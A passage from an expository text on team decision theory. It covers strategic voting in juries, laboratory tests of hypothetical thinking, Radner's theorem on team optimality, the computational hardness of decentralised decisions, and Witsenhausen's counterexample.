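Here "strategically" means that every juror follows the consistent solution for a jury of that size. In the two juries without a unanimity rule, jurors who vote according to their signals are already consistent. Unanimity still protects the innocent somewhat in the jury of three, but in the jury of six it is worse than the four-vote rule for both innocent and guilty defendants.

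Real juries talk before they vote, and they can fail to reach a verdict. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the model and finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium. In those equilibria, unanimity has a lower probability of error than any other voting rule. Talking helps because it gives the jurors the same observation. If all three know that the signals were "guilty", "guilty" and "innocent", each puts the probability of guilt at 0.7 and votes to convict without having to imagine what the others saw.

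### Whether people vote this way

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in the laboratory. They varied the size of the jury (three or six), the number of votes needed to convict (a majority or all), and whether members could deliberate first. Under unanimity, many subjects voted to convict when their private information indicated innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, which contradicts the theory. A model in which people make errors, but make an error less often when it would lower their expected payoff more, can account for both results.

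These votes fit the theory, but they don't show that anyone reasoned as it describes. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, note that such experiments test two assumptions together, that subjects vote strategically and that they have correct beliefs about the other voters. Any vote could be rational given suitable beliefs about the others. A subject might also vote to convict for another reason, such as not wanting to be the one person who sets the defendant free.

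Their own experiment removed the uncertainty about how the other voters would behave. A jar held ten balls, some red and some blue, and the subject knew how many of each. The computer drew one ball without showing it to her. She and two computer voters then voted for a colour, and she won 2 dollars if the majority was right. The computer voters followed a rule based on the ball's actual colour, and she knew the rule. If the ball was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a stated probability and red otherwise.

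Her best vote is always blue, however many red balls the jar holds, because her vote can change the result only if the ball is blue. If the ball is red, the two computer voters already decide the result correctly. With seven red balls, and computer voters that recognise a blue ball 90% of the time, voting red wins with probability 0.943 and voting blue with probability 0.997.

Without feedback, only 19% of subjects had begun to vote blue consistently after 40 rounds, compared with 47% of those who learned the ball and the votes after each round. Two questions that hinted at the reasoning made little difference. A full written explanation raised the share from 28% to 57% without feedback and from 52% to 62% with it. Many of those who got it wrong voted for the more common colour in the jar, as sincere voters would. Others voted for whichever colour the computer voters were more likely to choose.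 The published version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), puts the share who behave non-optimally at 50% to 80%, depending on feedback.

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the wrong votes in the example with seven red balls, although the right vote is worth only about 11 cents more than the wrong one. In a second experiment, new subjects saw the computer voters' choices before voting. When the two computers disagreed, the ball had to be blue, and 78% of subjects recognised this, even though they had learned from experience that their votes seldom mattered. When the experimenters asked the same people how to vote without seeing the other votes, only 21% gave the right advice. Most of them failed to draw from an imagined disagreement the conclusion they had drawn from a real one.

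A third experiment suggests that the difficulty doesn't come from the other voters' knowledge. The two computer voters knew nothing about the ball, and the subject won if at least one of the three votes matched its colour. At least one computer always voted red, so the subject had to vote blue to be sure of winning. By round 40, about 64% of subjects still hadn't worked this out. Esponda and Vespa also describe an earlier experiment, by Gary Charness and Dan Levin, that had no other voters or bidders. A card was worth 20 or 119 with equal probability, and a successful offer earned one and a half times the card's value minus the offer. An offer of 20 succeeds only with the 20 card, and gains 5 on average. An offer of 119 always succeeds, and loses 14.75 on average. About half the subjects chose the higher offer.

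Later findings are more mixed. In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found that many subjects voted as if they understood when their votes mattered in several variations of the jury game. They largely failed to do so in another variation, perhaps because the other players' strategies were counterintuitive. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) separates two parts of the task, updating on information one hasn't received yet and comparing several things one might learn. Neither would change a Bayesian's beliefs. In a later version, Aina and colleagues report that people treat a hypothetical signal as less informative than a real one. If so, the jurors in the example would tend to underestimate how informative two votes to convict would be.

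These findings don't count against the rule as advice, but they matter to anyone who writes instructions for a team, because "vote to convict even if your signal says innocent" is easier to follow than "maximise expected utility given your signal and the others' policies". They also make it riskier to assume that colleagues have reasoned their way to their best policies, so a member should base her calculation on what they actually do.

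### Different interests and different priors

In a game, each player i has her own utility u_i, and the same formula with u_i in place of u determines her best policy given the others' policies. The point about decisive votes also applies. If several firms bid for an oil field of uncertain size, a bid matters only when it wins, and it wins when the other firms' estimates led them to bid less. A firm should therefore estimate the field's value given that it has won. Bidders who don't do this tend to pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse.

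When utilities differ, an improvement for one player may be a loss for another. Suppose a juror thinks that convicting an innocent person is four times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. She wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above 0.8, while her two colleagues want to convict if it is above 0.5. The jury decides by majority after a discussion. Suppose she and one colleague saw "guilty" and the other saw "innocent". If she told the truth, her colleagues would put the probability of guilt at 0.7 and convict. If she claimed to have seen "innocent", they would put it at 0.3 and acquit, which she prefers. She therefore has a reason to lie that she would not have if the jurors shared the same utility.

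Free information never makes a team worse off, as Mahajan and Yüksel also point out, and the same is true of a single agent. But it can hurt players with different interests. Two farmers who know that frost will destroy one of their crops, but not whose, may both be glad to agree to share the surviving one. If, before agreeing, they learn from a forecast which farm will be hit, the other farmer will refuse, so beforehand both would have preferred not to have the forecast. If they shared a utility function, they would divide the crop in the same way with or without the forecast.

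Under Radner's definition, people who share a utility function but have different priors are not a team, and they can behave like people with different interests. Member i maximises the expectation of u under her own prior P_i. As with the searcher's weights, only the products P_i(X) · u matter, so changing her prior has the same effect as changing how much she cares about each world.

In the jury example, a different prior can have the same effect as a different utility. Suppose one juror starts with a probability of guilt of 0.2 instead of 0.5 and thinks both errors equally bad. She will convict only if the evidence is more than four times as likely given guilt as given innocence. The same threshold applies to a juror who starts at 0.5 but thinks a wrongful conviction four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If the three signals are "guilty", "guilty" and "innocent", the evidence favours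 guilt by only 7 to 3. The first juror ends at 0.37 and wants to acquit, while colleagues who started at 0.5 and share her utility end at 0.7 and want to convict. They already have the same evidence, so discussing it further won't settle their disagreement. In a discussion before a majority vote, she too would have a reason to lie about her signal.

People with the same prior can hold different opinions because they have observed different things. If the doubtful juror started at 0.2 because she had read a report that her colleagues hadn't seen, the report belongs in her observation. All three jurors may still have the same prior, and they can reach agreement if she shows the others the report. A difference of opinion takes the group outside the theory of teams only if it remains after they have all accounted for what they observed.

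Such a group can still choose a compromise. Give member i a positive weight λ_i, with the weights summing to one, and choose the policies that maximise the weighted sum of everyone's expected utilities. Because the utility is the same for all,

Σ_i λ_i Σ_X P_i(X) · u(A, X) = Σ_X (Σ_i λ_i P_i(X)) · u(A, X)

so the members would be acting as a team whose prior is the weighted average of their own. Judged by the members' own priors, these policies are Pareto-optimal. If two jurors start at 0.5 and the third at 0.2, equal weights give a shared prior of 0.4. After two "guilty" signals and one "innocent", the probability of guilt is 0.61, and the compromise is to convict. The third juror still puts it at 0.37, so under a unanimity rule the compromise works only if she votes against her own estimate.

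## When separate choices add up to the best joint policy

Suppose a jury of three needs unanimity to convict, and all three jurors always vote to acquit. No juror can change the verdict alone, so each juror's vote maximises her conditional expected utility given how the others vote. But half the defendants are guilty, so the jury reaches the correct verdict in only 50% of cases. If the jurors voted by their signals instead, and those signals were right 70% of the time, they would reach the correct verdict in 66% of cases.

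A set of policies is *team-optimal* if no other set has a higher prior expected utility. It is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can raise the prior expected utility by changing only her own policy. The policies of the jurors who always acquit are person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal. In game theory, such policies form a Nash equilibrium of a game in which every player has the same utility.

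### From the best joint policy to each member's choice

Every team-optimal set of policies is also person-by-person optimal. A change by one member is just a joint change in which everyone else's policy happens to stay the same, so if no joint change improves on the set A*, no single member's change does either:

EU(A*) ≥ EU(A_i, A*_{−i}) for every member i and every policy A_i

The rows of one member's table don't affect one another, so her policy is the best she can do given the others' policies exactly when it maximises conditional expected utility at every observation with positive probability. The members' policies are therefore person-by-person optimal if and only if every member follows the rule at those observations.

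*Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) uses this kind of reasoning to answer Austen-Smith and Banks's finding that sincere voting may not be an equilibrium. McLennan showed that whenever sincere voting makes a group more reliable than any of its members, some equilibrium does too. The best set of policies is at least as good as sincere voting, and it is an equilibrium because no voter can improve on it by changing only their own policy.

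In the majority jury whose signals read "guilty" for 90% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones, a single juror is right 75% of the time and three sincere jurors are right 81% of the time. But sincere voting is not an equilibrium. If one juror always votes to acquit and the other two follow their signals, the jury convicts only when both of those two see "guilty", which happens for 81% of guilty defendants and 16% of innocent ones. The jury is then right in 82.5% of cases, and no juror can improve on this by changing her policy alone.

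McLennan adds that the equilibrium can be symmetric if the situation is. Suppose all three jurors use the best policy they could share, which may be randomised. If one of them could gain by shifting slightly towards another policy, all three could gain about three times as much by making the same small shift together, so the shared policy would not have been the best. But requiring symmetry can make the jury less accurate. In the unanimous jury with 70% signals, the best shared policy is randomised and makes the jury right 68% of the time, compared with 70% if one juror always votes to convict and the other two follow their signals.

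### Two homes and one film

McLennan's result guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but a team can still settle on the wrong one, as a smaller example shows. Two friends, a woman and a man, want to watch a film together, and each must decide whose home to be at without hearing from the other. Only she can see whether her Netflix has the film (probability 0.6), and only he can see whether the DVD is at his home (probability 0.5, independent of Netflix). Their shared utility is 10 if they meet where the film is and 0 otherwise.

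These are the prior expected utilities of their policies, leaving out the perverse ones of going to the other's home only when the film is at one's own:

| | He always goes to hers | He always stays at his | He stays if he has the DVD, otherwise goes to hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always stays at hers | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| She always goes to his | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| She stays if Netflix has it, otherwise goes to his | 6 | 2 | 5 |

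The highest value is 6, which they get by always meeting at her home. Always meeting at his home is worth 5, but it is still person-by-person optimal because no entry in the same row or column is above 5. On an evening when her Netflix has the film, she knows that it is at her home and that there is only an even chance of finding it at his. She still follows the rule correctly by going to his home, because he will be there, which makes going worth 5 to them and staying in worth 0.

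They don't do better when each relies on what they can see. If each stays at home when the film is there and goes to the other's home when it isn't, they miss each other half the time, either because both have the film or because neither does. They would do better if she could send him a single message saying whether Netflix has the film. They could then meet at hers when it does and at his when it doesn't, for 6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 8. This is as much as they could get by pooling everything they know.

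To move from his home to hers, they have to change policy together, and half-measures are worse than either plan. Let her be at her own home with probability p, and let him be there with probability q, both ignoring what they see. The expected utility is

6pq + 5(1 − p)(1 − q)

As p and q increase together from 0 to 1, this falls from 5 to about 2.7, then rises to 6. Two peaks with a dip between them are typical of problems in which separate choices don't add up to the best joint policy.

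### Radner's theorem

Radner's 1962 paper gave conditions that exclude the dip. His result is usually stated for members who minimise a shared cost instead of maximising a utility. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) summarises it as showing that, for a class of static teams whose cost is continuously differentiable and strictly convex, there is a team-optimal set of policies, which is also the only person-by-person optimal set.

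A cost is convex if the cost of the average of two sets of actions is never higher than the average of their costs, and strictly convex if it is always lower when the two sets differ. Yüksel and Saldi give the full conditions in a later version that builds on work by Krainak and colleagues:

- The team is static, so no member's action affects what another observes.
- Each action is a number, or a list of numbers, that the member can vary freely.
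- In each world, the cost is convex in all the actions together and has continuous derivatives.
- The expected cost is bounded below, and the expected effect of changing from the candidate policies to any others with a finite expected cost is well defined.

Under these conditions, a set of policies with a finite expected cost is team-optimal if, at almost every observation, no member can lower her conditional expected cost by slightly changing her action. Strict convexity is needed only to make the solution unique.

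To prove this, suppose that the policies A are person-by-person optimal, but that B has a lower expected cost. Let every member move a tenth of the way from A to B in each row of her table. The observations stay the same because the team is static, so in every world each action moves a tenth of the way. By convexity, the expected cost falls by at least a tenth of the difference in cost between A and B. The same holds in proportion for any smaller fraction, so the cost begins to fall at a positive rate as soon as the team leaves A. For a smooth cost, this rate is the sum of the rates that the members would produce by moving one at a time, so at least one member could have lowered the cost alone. This contradicts the assumption that A is person-by-person optimal.

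The second step fails if the cost has a kink. Two colleagues are to meet for lunch and arrive a₁ and a₂ hours after noon. Both would like to eat at one o'clock, and neither likes to wait, so their shared cost is

2|a₁ − a₂| + (a₁ − 1)² + (a₂ − 1)²

This is strictly convex, and it is 0 if both come at one. If both come at noon, it is 2. If only one of them came t hours later, it would rise to 2 + t², because the waiting would outweigh the benefit of the better hour. Noon is therefore person-by-person optimal, as is every other common time from noon to two o'clock. A problem with kinks can still be manageable if one solves for all the policies at once. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* gives an example with a polyhedral payoff, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces, and finds the optimal team policies by linear programming.

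The two friends' problem fails the conditions more thoroughly, because "her home" and "his home" are separate options with nothing between them. Replacing the options with probabilities makes the choices continuous, but the formula with p and q still has its dip.

### Two bakeries

Radner's theorem is most useful when the cost is quadratic and the observations are Gaussian, that is, normally distributed. One firm has two bakeries that supply the same town. Each manager sees how far the orders from her own district are above or below normal, y₁ or y₂, and chooses how much more or less than usual to bake, a₁ or a₂. Vans can carry bread from one district to the other, so only the total has to match. The cost is

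(a₁ + a₂ − y₁ − y₂)² + a₁² + a₂²

where the first term stands for shortages and waste, and the others for overtime and idle ovens. The signals y₁ and y₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r.

Manager 1 sees y₁ and knows her colleague's policy. The slope of her conditional expected cost is zero when

a₁ = ½ (y₁ + E[y₂ | y₁] − E[a₂ | y₁])

She covers half of what she expects the town to need beyond what her colleague will bake. For Gaussian signals of this kind, E[y₂ | y₁] = r·y₁. If her colleague's policy is to bake k·y₂, her own best action is therefore ½(1 + r − kr)·y₁. Both use the same multiple when k = ½(1 + r − kr), which gives

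k = (1 + r)/(2 + r)

So far we know only that this pair of policies is person-by-person optimal, and we found it by guessing that each manager would multiply her signal by a constant. But because the cost is smooth and strictly convex, Radner's theorem implies that every other pair of policies does worse, including nonlinear ones. Gupta and colleagues state the general result that in static teams with quadratic costs and Gaussian signals, linear policies that are person-by-person optimal are also team-optimal.

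The expected cost is 2(1 + r)/(2 + r). If the managers pooled their signals, each would bake a third of y₁ + y₂, and the cost would be 2(1 + r)/3. If neither saw a signal, both would bake the usual amount, at a cost of 2(1 + r).

| Correlation r | Multiple of own signal | Cost with own signals | Cost with pooled signals | Cost with no signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
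| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 |

At r = 0, each manager knows nothing about the other district and covers half of her own orders, and a telephone call before baking would save a third of the cost. At r = 1, orders in the two districts are always equal, so neither manager would learn anything from the call. When r is negative, high orders in one district tend to go with low orders in the other, so a manager who sees high orders should cover a smaller share of them.

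### Choosing among several solutions

When Radner's conditions hold strictly, managers who work out their policies separately will arrive at the same joint policy. The two friends might still miss each other, because each maximizes conditional expected utility by going where the other will be, and the rule doesn't determine where that is. They need some other way to settle on the same place.

The easiest remedy is to agree beforehand. If they decided last week to meet at her home, they need no message tonight. *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures* (Baruah, Teli and Kulkarni, 2026) describes person-by-person optimal policies as those one can expect from players who can't communicate before the game. Even this may be optimistic when several pairs of policies are person-by-person optimal. If she goes to her home and he goes to his, each follows a policy from one of those pairs, but they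 don't meet.

A central designer can also choose the policies. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes a "team manager" who knows what information every member has and calculates the team optimum for all of them. The manager can do this before anyone observes anything, because the calculation uses only the probabilities of what each member might see.

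Xu and colleagues mainly study members who don't adopt the team's objective. They give a necessary and sufficient condition for every equilibrium of the members' game to be team-optimal, and they bound the difference when the condition fails. Their model leaves out private observations, but it shows how a team can go wrong even if its members agree on what everything is worth. Suppose two drivers for one haulier send u₁ and u₂ loads along a road. Each load earns 6, driver i has running costs of u_i², and congestion costs driver i another u_i(u₁ + u₂). The haulier does best when each driver sends 1 load, for a total gain of 6. If each driver counts only his own share of the gain, he ignores the delay he causes the other, and both send 1.2 loads, for a total gain of 5.76. With a charge of 1 per load, each would send 1 load. Xu and colleagues study how a leader could find such adjustments when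 he has to infer the members' objectives from their responses alone.

Without an agreement or a designer, the members might improve their policies in turn, each choosing the best reply to what the others currently do. Every strict improvement raises the prior expected utility, so with finitely many policies the process must stop at a person-by-person optimal set. The bakeries approach the team optimum this way. With r = 0.5, if one manager starts by ignoring her signal, the other's best multiple is 0.75. The first manager's best reply to that is 0.5625, and the next replies are 0.609 and 0.598, converging to the optimum of 0.6. Yüksel and Saldi note that updating in turn may converge to an optimal solution when the problem is convex.

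The friends who always meet at his home are stuck from the start, because neither can raise the value by changing only their own choices. They could escape by also accepting changes that leave the value the same. When he doesn't have the DVD, it makes no difference where he goes, so he can go to her home. She then loses nothing by staying in when Netflix has the film. Once she does that, his best reply is to go to her home every time, which raises the value to 6. But if they enjoyed each other's company even slightly without a film, his first change would lower the value, and they would stay at 5.

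This matters for Wentworth's picture of a company or an organism as a single agent. He argues that if a system can't be improved as a whole, each of its parts maximises conditional expected utility. An observer who finds that every part does this can't infer that the whole is beyond improvement. A company whose departments each adapted to the others may be stuck, like the friends, with a joint policy that could be better.

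Best replies can reach the optimum even when Radner's conditions don't hold. Baruah and colleagues analyse one such problem, the physicists' game with two coins and yes-or-no answers. Whatever fixed rule one player uses, the other's best reply wins three times in four, the most that fixed rules can achieve. But if both players answer at random, they win half the time, and neither can do better by changing only their own strategy.

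Baruah and colleagues also let the players measure a fixed pair of entangled particles. They fix the pair in advance because players who can't communicate couldn't agree on one. Projective measurements are a standard class that a few numbers describe. In the static game, some pair of them is always team-optimal, and if one player uses a projective measurement, the other has a best reply that is also projective. Neither property holds in general when one player's action affects what the other sees.

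### Reasoning as a team

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people can select a good solution through *team reasoning*, in which each person asks what the group should do and then does her part. Their standard example is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low" and can't communicate. Both get 10 if they both choose high, 1 if they both choose low, and nothing otherwise. Choosing high seems obviously right, but a player who asks what she should do, given what the other will do, learns only that she should match him. Trying to predict him doesn't help, because he is trying to predict her. If she asks what the two of them should do, she finds that the best pair of choices is for both to choose high, so she chooses high.

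The two friends can reason the same way. The best entry in their table is 6, so he goes to her home and she makes sure to be there when Netflix has the film. Team reasoning doesn't conflict with the conditional expected utility rule, since the easy direction of the proof guarantees that each part of the best plan is the best reply to the rest. It adds a way to choose among plans that all satisfy the rule.

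Sugden stressed that a person needs some reason to think the others are reasoning as a team too. Bacharach considered what to do when they might not be. Suppose that, whatever the plan, the man forgets it with probability q and stays at home. If the plan is to meet at her home, she should stay there when Netflix has the film and otherwise go to his, in case he has forgotten. This plan is worth 6(1 − q) + 2q. Meeting at his home is worth 5 whatever q is, so it is the better plan if q is above a quarter. At q = 0.4, the first plan is worth only 4.4. It is still person-by-person optimal, because neither has a reason to depart from it alone if he expects her to follow it and she expects him to follow it unless he forgets. A team reasoner would compare the plans as wholes and choose to meet at his home.

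Philosophers and economists disagree about whether this is a separate kind of rationality or ordinary reasoning with an extra assumption about what others will do. For a pair with one obviously best plan, the dispute has little practical effect. In larger teams, the best plan may also be too hard for anyone to find.

### How hard the best policies are to find

Two people sit in separate rooms. Each receives the name of a country on the same map and must name one of three colours. If they have the same country, their colours must match, and if their countries share a border, their colours must differ. In all other cases, any answers will do. They succeed every time only if both use the same valid colouring of the whole map. Finding a plan that always works therefore means colouring the map with three colours, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every map. The task would be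 trivial if they could compare names before answering.

Computer scientists describe such problems as NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but the time every known method takes to find one grows very rapidly with the size of the problem in the worst cases. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, proved that deciding whether two agents can always reach compatible decisions without communicating is easy if each has two options, but NP-complete if one has three or more. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, showed that the problem is also NP-complete for three agents with two options each.

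These results concern whether a team can succeed in every case. Most teams can't, so they try to fail as rarely as possible. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that minimising the expected cost of a finite static team is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. This is true even when the team has two members with two actions each and every cost is 0 or 1.

In one of their examples, two sensors each send a single yes or no to a control room, which accepts a hypothesis, such as that there is a fire, only if both answers are yes. Suppose each sensor has 20 possible readings. If the readings are independent given whether there is a fire, each sensor need only compare the strength of its evidence with a threshold. That leaves 21 candidate rules per sensor and 441 pairs to try. Without independence, a full search would cover 2⁴⁰ pairs, about a trillion. For any fixed rule for the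 first sensor, the second sensor's best answer to each reading can be found quickly, but there are still 2²⁰ rules to try for the first, about a million, and the number doubles with each additional possible reading. The problem remains NP-complete even if someone who saw both readings would never make a mistake.

Tsitsiklis and Athans attribute the difficulty to the gap between person-by-person optimality and team optimality. Person-by-person optimal policies may be relatively easy to find, but there is no simple test of whether they are also team-optimal. Convexity provides such a test in Radner's setting. Continuous actions alone are not enough, since a continuous problem without convexity can also have many person-by-person optima.

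A proof of NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and Tsitsiklis and Athans accept that average performance may matter more in practice. Some problems also become smaller when members discard parts of their observations that can't affect the best policy. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes work by Wu, Lemon and Lall on which summaries of the observations keep everything needed to find that policy. Tsitsiklis and Athans recommend looking for approximate solutions and letting members exchange some messages, even when a perfect plan wouldn't need them. In the map example, there may be a valid colouring that lets the two people succeed in silence, but it is much easier for one of them to tell the other the name of her country.

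## Actions that change what other decision makers observe

A team is *dynamic* if one member's action affects what another observes, and *static* otherwise. For example, a baker who comes in late can learn something about the morning's orders by counting the loaves already on the shelves. The count depends partly on the orders and partly on how much his colleague decided to bake, so he has to know her policy to interpret it. A member of a dynamic team may need to know the policies of those who acted before her to list the worlds that fit her observation, while a member of a static team can list them without knowing what anyone else does.

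### A signal that costs something

A woman sees whether a fair coin lands on 0 or 1, and then picks 0 or 1. A man sees her pick but not the coin, and guesses how the coin landed. The team loses 1 if she picks 1 and earns 10 if he guesses correctly.

Suppose he sees a 0. If her policy is to copy the coin, he can rule out the world where the coin shows 1. If her policy is to pick 0 whatever happens, he can't rule out either world. These are the prior expected utilities:

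| | He names her pick | He names the opposite | He always names 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She copies the coin | 9.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| She picks the opposite | −0.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| She always picks 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The team does best when he can tell from her pick what the coin shows. Mahajan and Yüksel call communication through actions *signalling*. But if she always picks 0 and he always names 0, they get only 5, and neither can improve on this alone. Signalling would lower their payoff while he ignores her pick, and he learns nothing about the coin from a pick that never changes.

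They stay there because of how he plans to answer a 1. If he planned to answer it with "1", she would gain 4.5 by starting to copy the coin. But conditioning gives him no reason to plan this, because a 1 has probability zero while she always picks 0.

Much of the original derivation survives. Once her policy is fixed, his observation is again a function of the world, f₂(X, A₁(f₁(X))), and he can add up the worlds that produce it as before. She can still leave out the worlds that her own observation rules out, because her entry for o₁ has no effect in them. But her action a now appears twice in the sum she maximises:

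Σ_{X : f₁(X) = o₁} P(X) · u(a, A₂(f₂(X, a)), X)

Her choice affects the utility directly and also determines which row of his table he uses. Suppose he names whatever she picks, and the coin shows 1. Picking 1 then gives the team a utility of 9, and picking 0 gives it 0. If she treated his answer as fixed, she would notice only that picking 1 lowers the team's utility by 1.

The team also can't always find its policies by working backwards from the last decision. One person who makes several decisions and forgets nothing can do this, because her best last action doesn't depend on why she took the earlier ones. Nayyar and Teneketzis (2019), in *Common Knowledge and Sequential Team Problems*, give a small example where it fails for a team. The first member sees a bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and picks 0 or 1. The second sees only the pick and must name the sum of the two numbers,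 with a penalty equal to the square of his error. Two plans avoid any penalty: she copies the bit and he doubles her pick, or she picks the opposite and he always says 1. If they follow different plans, he is wrong by 1 every time. No rule of his is best against both of her policies, so the team can't work out his part before settling hers. If he could also see the bit, he could add the two numbers, whatever she did.

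### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The two bakeries in the previous section formed a linear-quadratic-Gaussian team: the observations were Gaussian, the cost was quadratic, and each manager did best by multiplying her signal by a constant. A single controller who remembers everything also has linear optimal policies in problems of this type. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed that two controllers may not, even in a problem that takes three short equations to state:

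x₁ = x₀ + u₁

y = x₁ + n

x₂ = x₁ − u₂

The first member sees the starting state x₀, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and shifts it by u₁. The second sees the new state x₁ blurred by Gaussian noise n with standard deviation 1, and subtracts u₂. They want to minimise

E[k²u₁² + x₂²]

The first member knows the state exactly but is penalized for moving it, while the second can move it without penalty but doesn't know exactly where it is.

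The second member's part is easy once he knows her policy. His cost is the squared difference between x₁ and u₂, so, like the statistician with a squared-error loss, he should choose the average value given what he saw:

u₂ = E[x₁ | y]

Any other u₂ adds the square of its distance from this average. If we assume that he responds this way, the problem reduces to choosing f, the function that turns x₀ into x₁:

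minimise k² E[(f(x₀) − x₀)²] + E[Var(f(x₀) | y)]

The first term is convex in f, but the second, his remaining error, isn't. That error is zero if she moves every state to the same place, since he then knows where the state is. It is also close to zero if she moves the states to a few places so far apart that the noise rarely makes him mistake one for another. In between, it can be large.

The difficulty appears even among linear policies. In the standard benchmark, k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If she multiplies the state by 0.958, her penalty for changing the state is almost zero and his expected squared error is 0.958. If she multiplies it by 0.042, her penalty is 0.918 and his error is 0.042. Either way, the total is 0.96, the lowest possible with a linear policy. The average of the two policies multiplies the state by 0.5, which makes her penalty 0.25, his error 0.86, and the total 1.11. If the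 total were a convex function of the policy, the average policy's total could not exceed 0.96.

Witsenhausen's alternative was for her to move every positive state to 5 and every negative one to −5. She pays 0.404, and the two places are ten standard deviations of noise apart, so his error is only about 0.00002. Later researchers used more levels, which shortened her moves but made the levels harder to tell apart, and they gave each level a slight slope. *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2014) lists the main results up to that time:

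| First member's policy | Cost on the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Best linear | 0.96 |
| Two levels (Witsenhausen, 1968) | 0.404 |
| Four levels | 0.190 |
| Five sloped levels | 0.1701 |
| Seven sloped levels | 0.1671 |
| Eight sloped levels | 0.1669 |

The last figure, 0.16692462, is about a sixth of the best linear cost. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) reported it in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* as the lowest then known. Later searches have found lower costs, and Tseng, in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, credits an earlier algorithm with the best results known when he wrote.

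With other parameters the advantage can be as large as one likes. Suppose k = 0.01 and σ = 100, and the first member rounds the state to the nearest multiple of 10. She never moves it by more than 5, which adds little to the total cost, and the noise rarely pushes it past the halfway point between two multiples. The total cost is about 0.0009, compared with about 1 for the best linear policy.

Witsenhausen proved that a best policy exists, but as Gupta and colleagues noted in 2015, nobody knew its explicit form. Lu and Li claim in an October 2026 preprint, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, to have found exactly when it is linear. They say it is always linear if σ is at most 1/2, and for larger σ only if k is above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. For σ = 5, their formula puts the threshold at about 1.98, far above the benchmark's k of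 0.2. Below the threshold, they claim, the ratio f(x₀)/x₀ does not approach a limit as x₀ grows. If that is right, no policy with finitely many steps is exactly optimal, nor is any finite combination of polynomials, exponentials and logarithms.

The preprint is new and unreviewed, and Lu and Li say AI helped them expand their arguments into detailed derivations. Their numerical check is consistent with the claim but can't prove it. They searched for non-linear improvements at 192 pairs of k and σ and found them at 39, all below the threshold. The search found none at 67 other pairs below the threshold, although the theorem implies that an improvement exists at each.

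The non-linearity depends on the cost as well as on who knows what. Mahajan and Yüksel compare the counterexample with the Gaussian test channel, in which the members have the same information as in the counterexample but a different cost. In the test channel, the second member has to estimate the original x₀, the cost increases with the size of the signal the first member sends, and the best policies are linear. Witsenhausen's cost includes a product of the two members' choices, because the second member has to match the state after the first has moved it, and the first can move it to places that are easy to recognise.

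Gupta and colleagues point out that such problems may have no best policy when the random quantities, including the noise, take only finitely many values. Suppose the first member of a test channel sees 1 or −1, and the noise is also 1 or −1. She can send a thousandth of what she sees, and the second member can work it out exactly from the last digits of his reading. A millionth would work just as well and incur a smaller penalty. She can improve any nonzero signal by making it smaller, but if she sends zero, he learns nothing about what she saw.

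### Knowing what earlier members knew

Suppose the late baker also knows how many orders his colleague had seen. She had orders for 40 more loaves than usual, and her policy is to bake half of the extra loaves ordered. He can work out that she baked 20 extra loaves, subtract them from the count on the shelves, and treat the rest as information about the world. He can now learn as much from the shelves as if she had not baked the extra loaves, and he gains nothing if she uses her baking to signal to him.

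Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, turned this into a general condition. A team's information is *partially nested* if, whenever one member's action affects another's observation, directly or through others, the second member also knows everything the first knew when acting. In their linear setting, member i observes

z_i = H_i ξ + Σ_j D_ij u_j

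where ξ stands for everything uncertain in the world, the matrix H_i describes how it enters the observation, and D_ij describes how member j's action does. If member i knows z_j and j's policy, she can calculate u_j and subtract D_ij u_j. Starting with the members whom nobody influenced and working forwards, one can remove every action from every observation. The remaining observations depend only on ξ, so the team has become static. If the cost is quadratic and strictly convex in the actions and ξ is Gaussian, Radner's theorem then gives a unique team optimum, with linear policies.

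Witsenhausen's problem isn't partially nested, because the second member doesn't know x₀. If he did, the first member could leave the state unchanged and the second could cancel it exactly, at a total cost of zero.

The condition can hold even when information is delayed. Ho and Chu consider two linked machines, each with its own controller. Each controller gets the readings from its own machine immediately and those from the other machine one step later. If an action also takes one step to affect the other machine, its effect arrives no earlier than the information it was based on, so the best policies are linear. If a third machine affects the first only through the second, the third machine's readings can take two steps to reach the first controller and the condition still holds.

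The subtraction requires members to follow deterministic policies. If a colleague tosses a coin to decide what to do, the others can't work out what she did from what she saw. But a team with a prior gains nothing from randomising, so it loses nothing by forbidding it.

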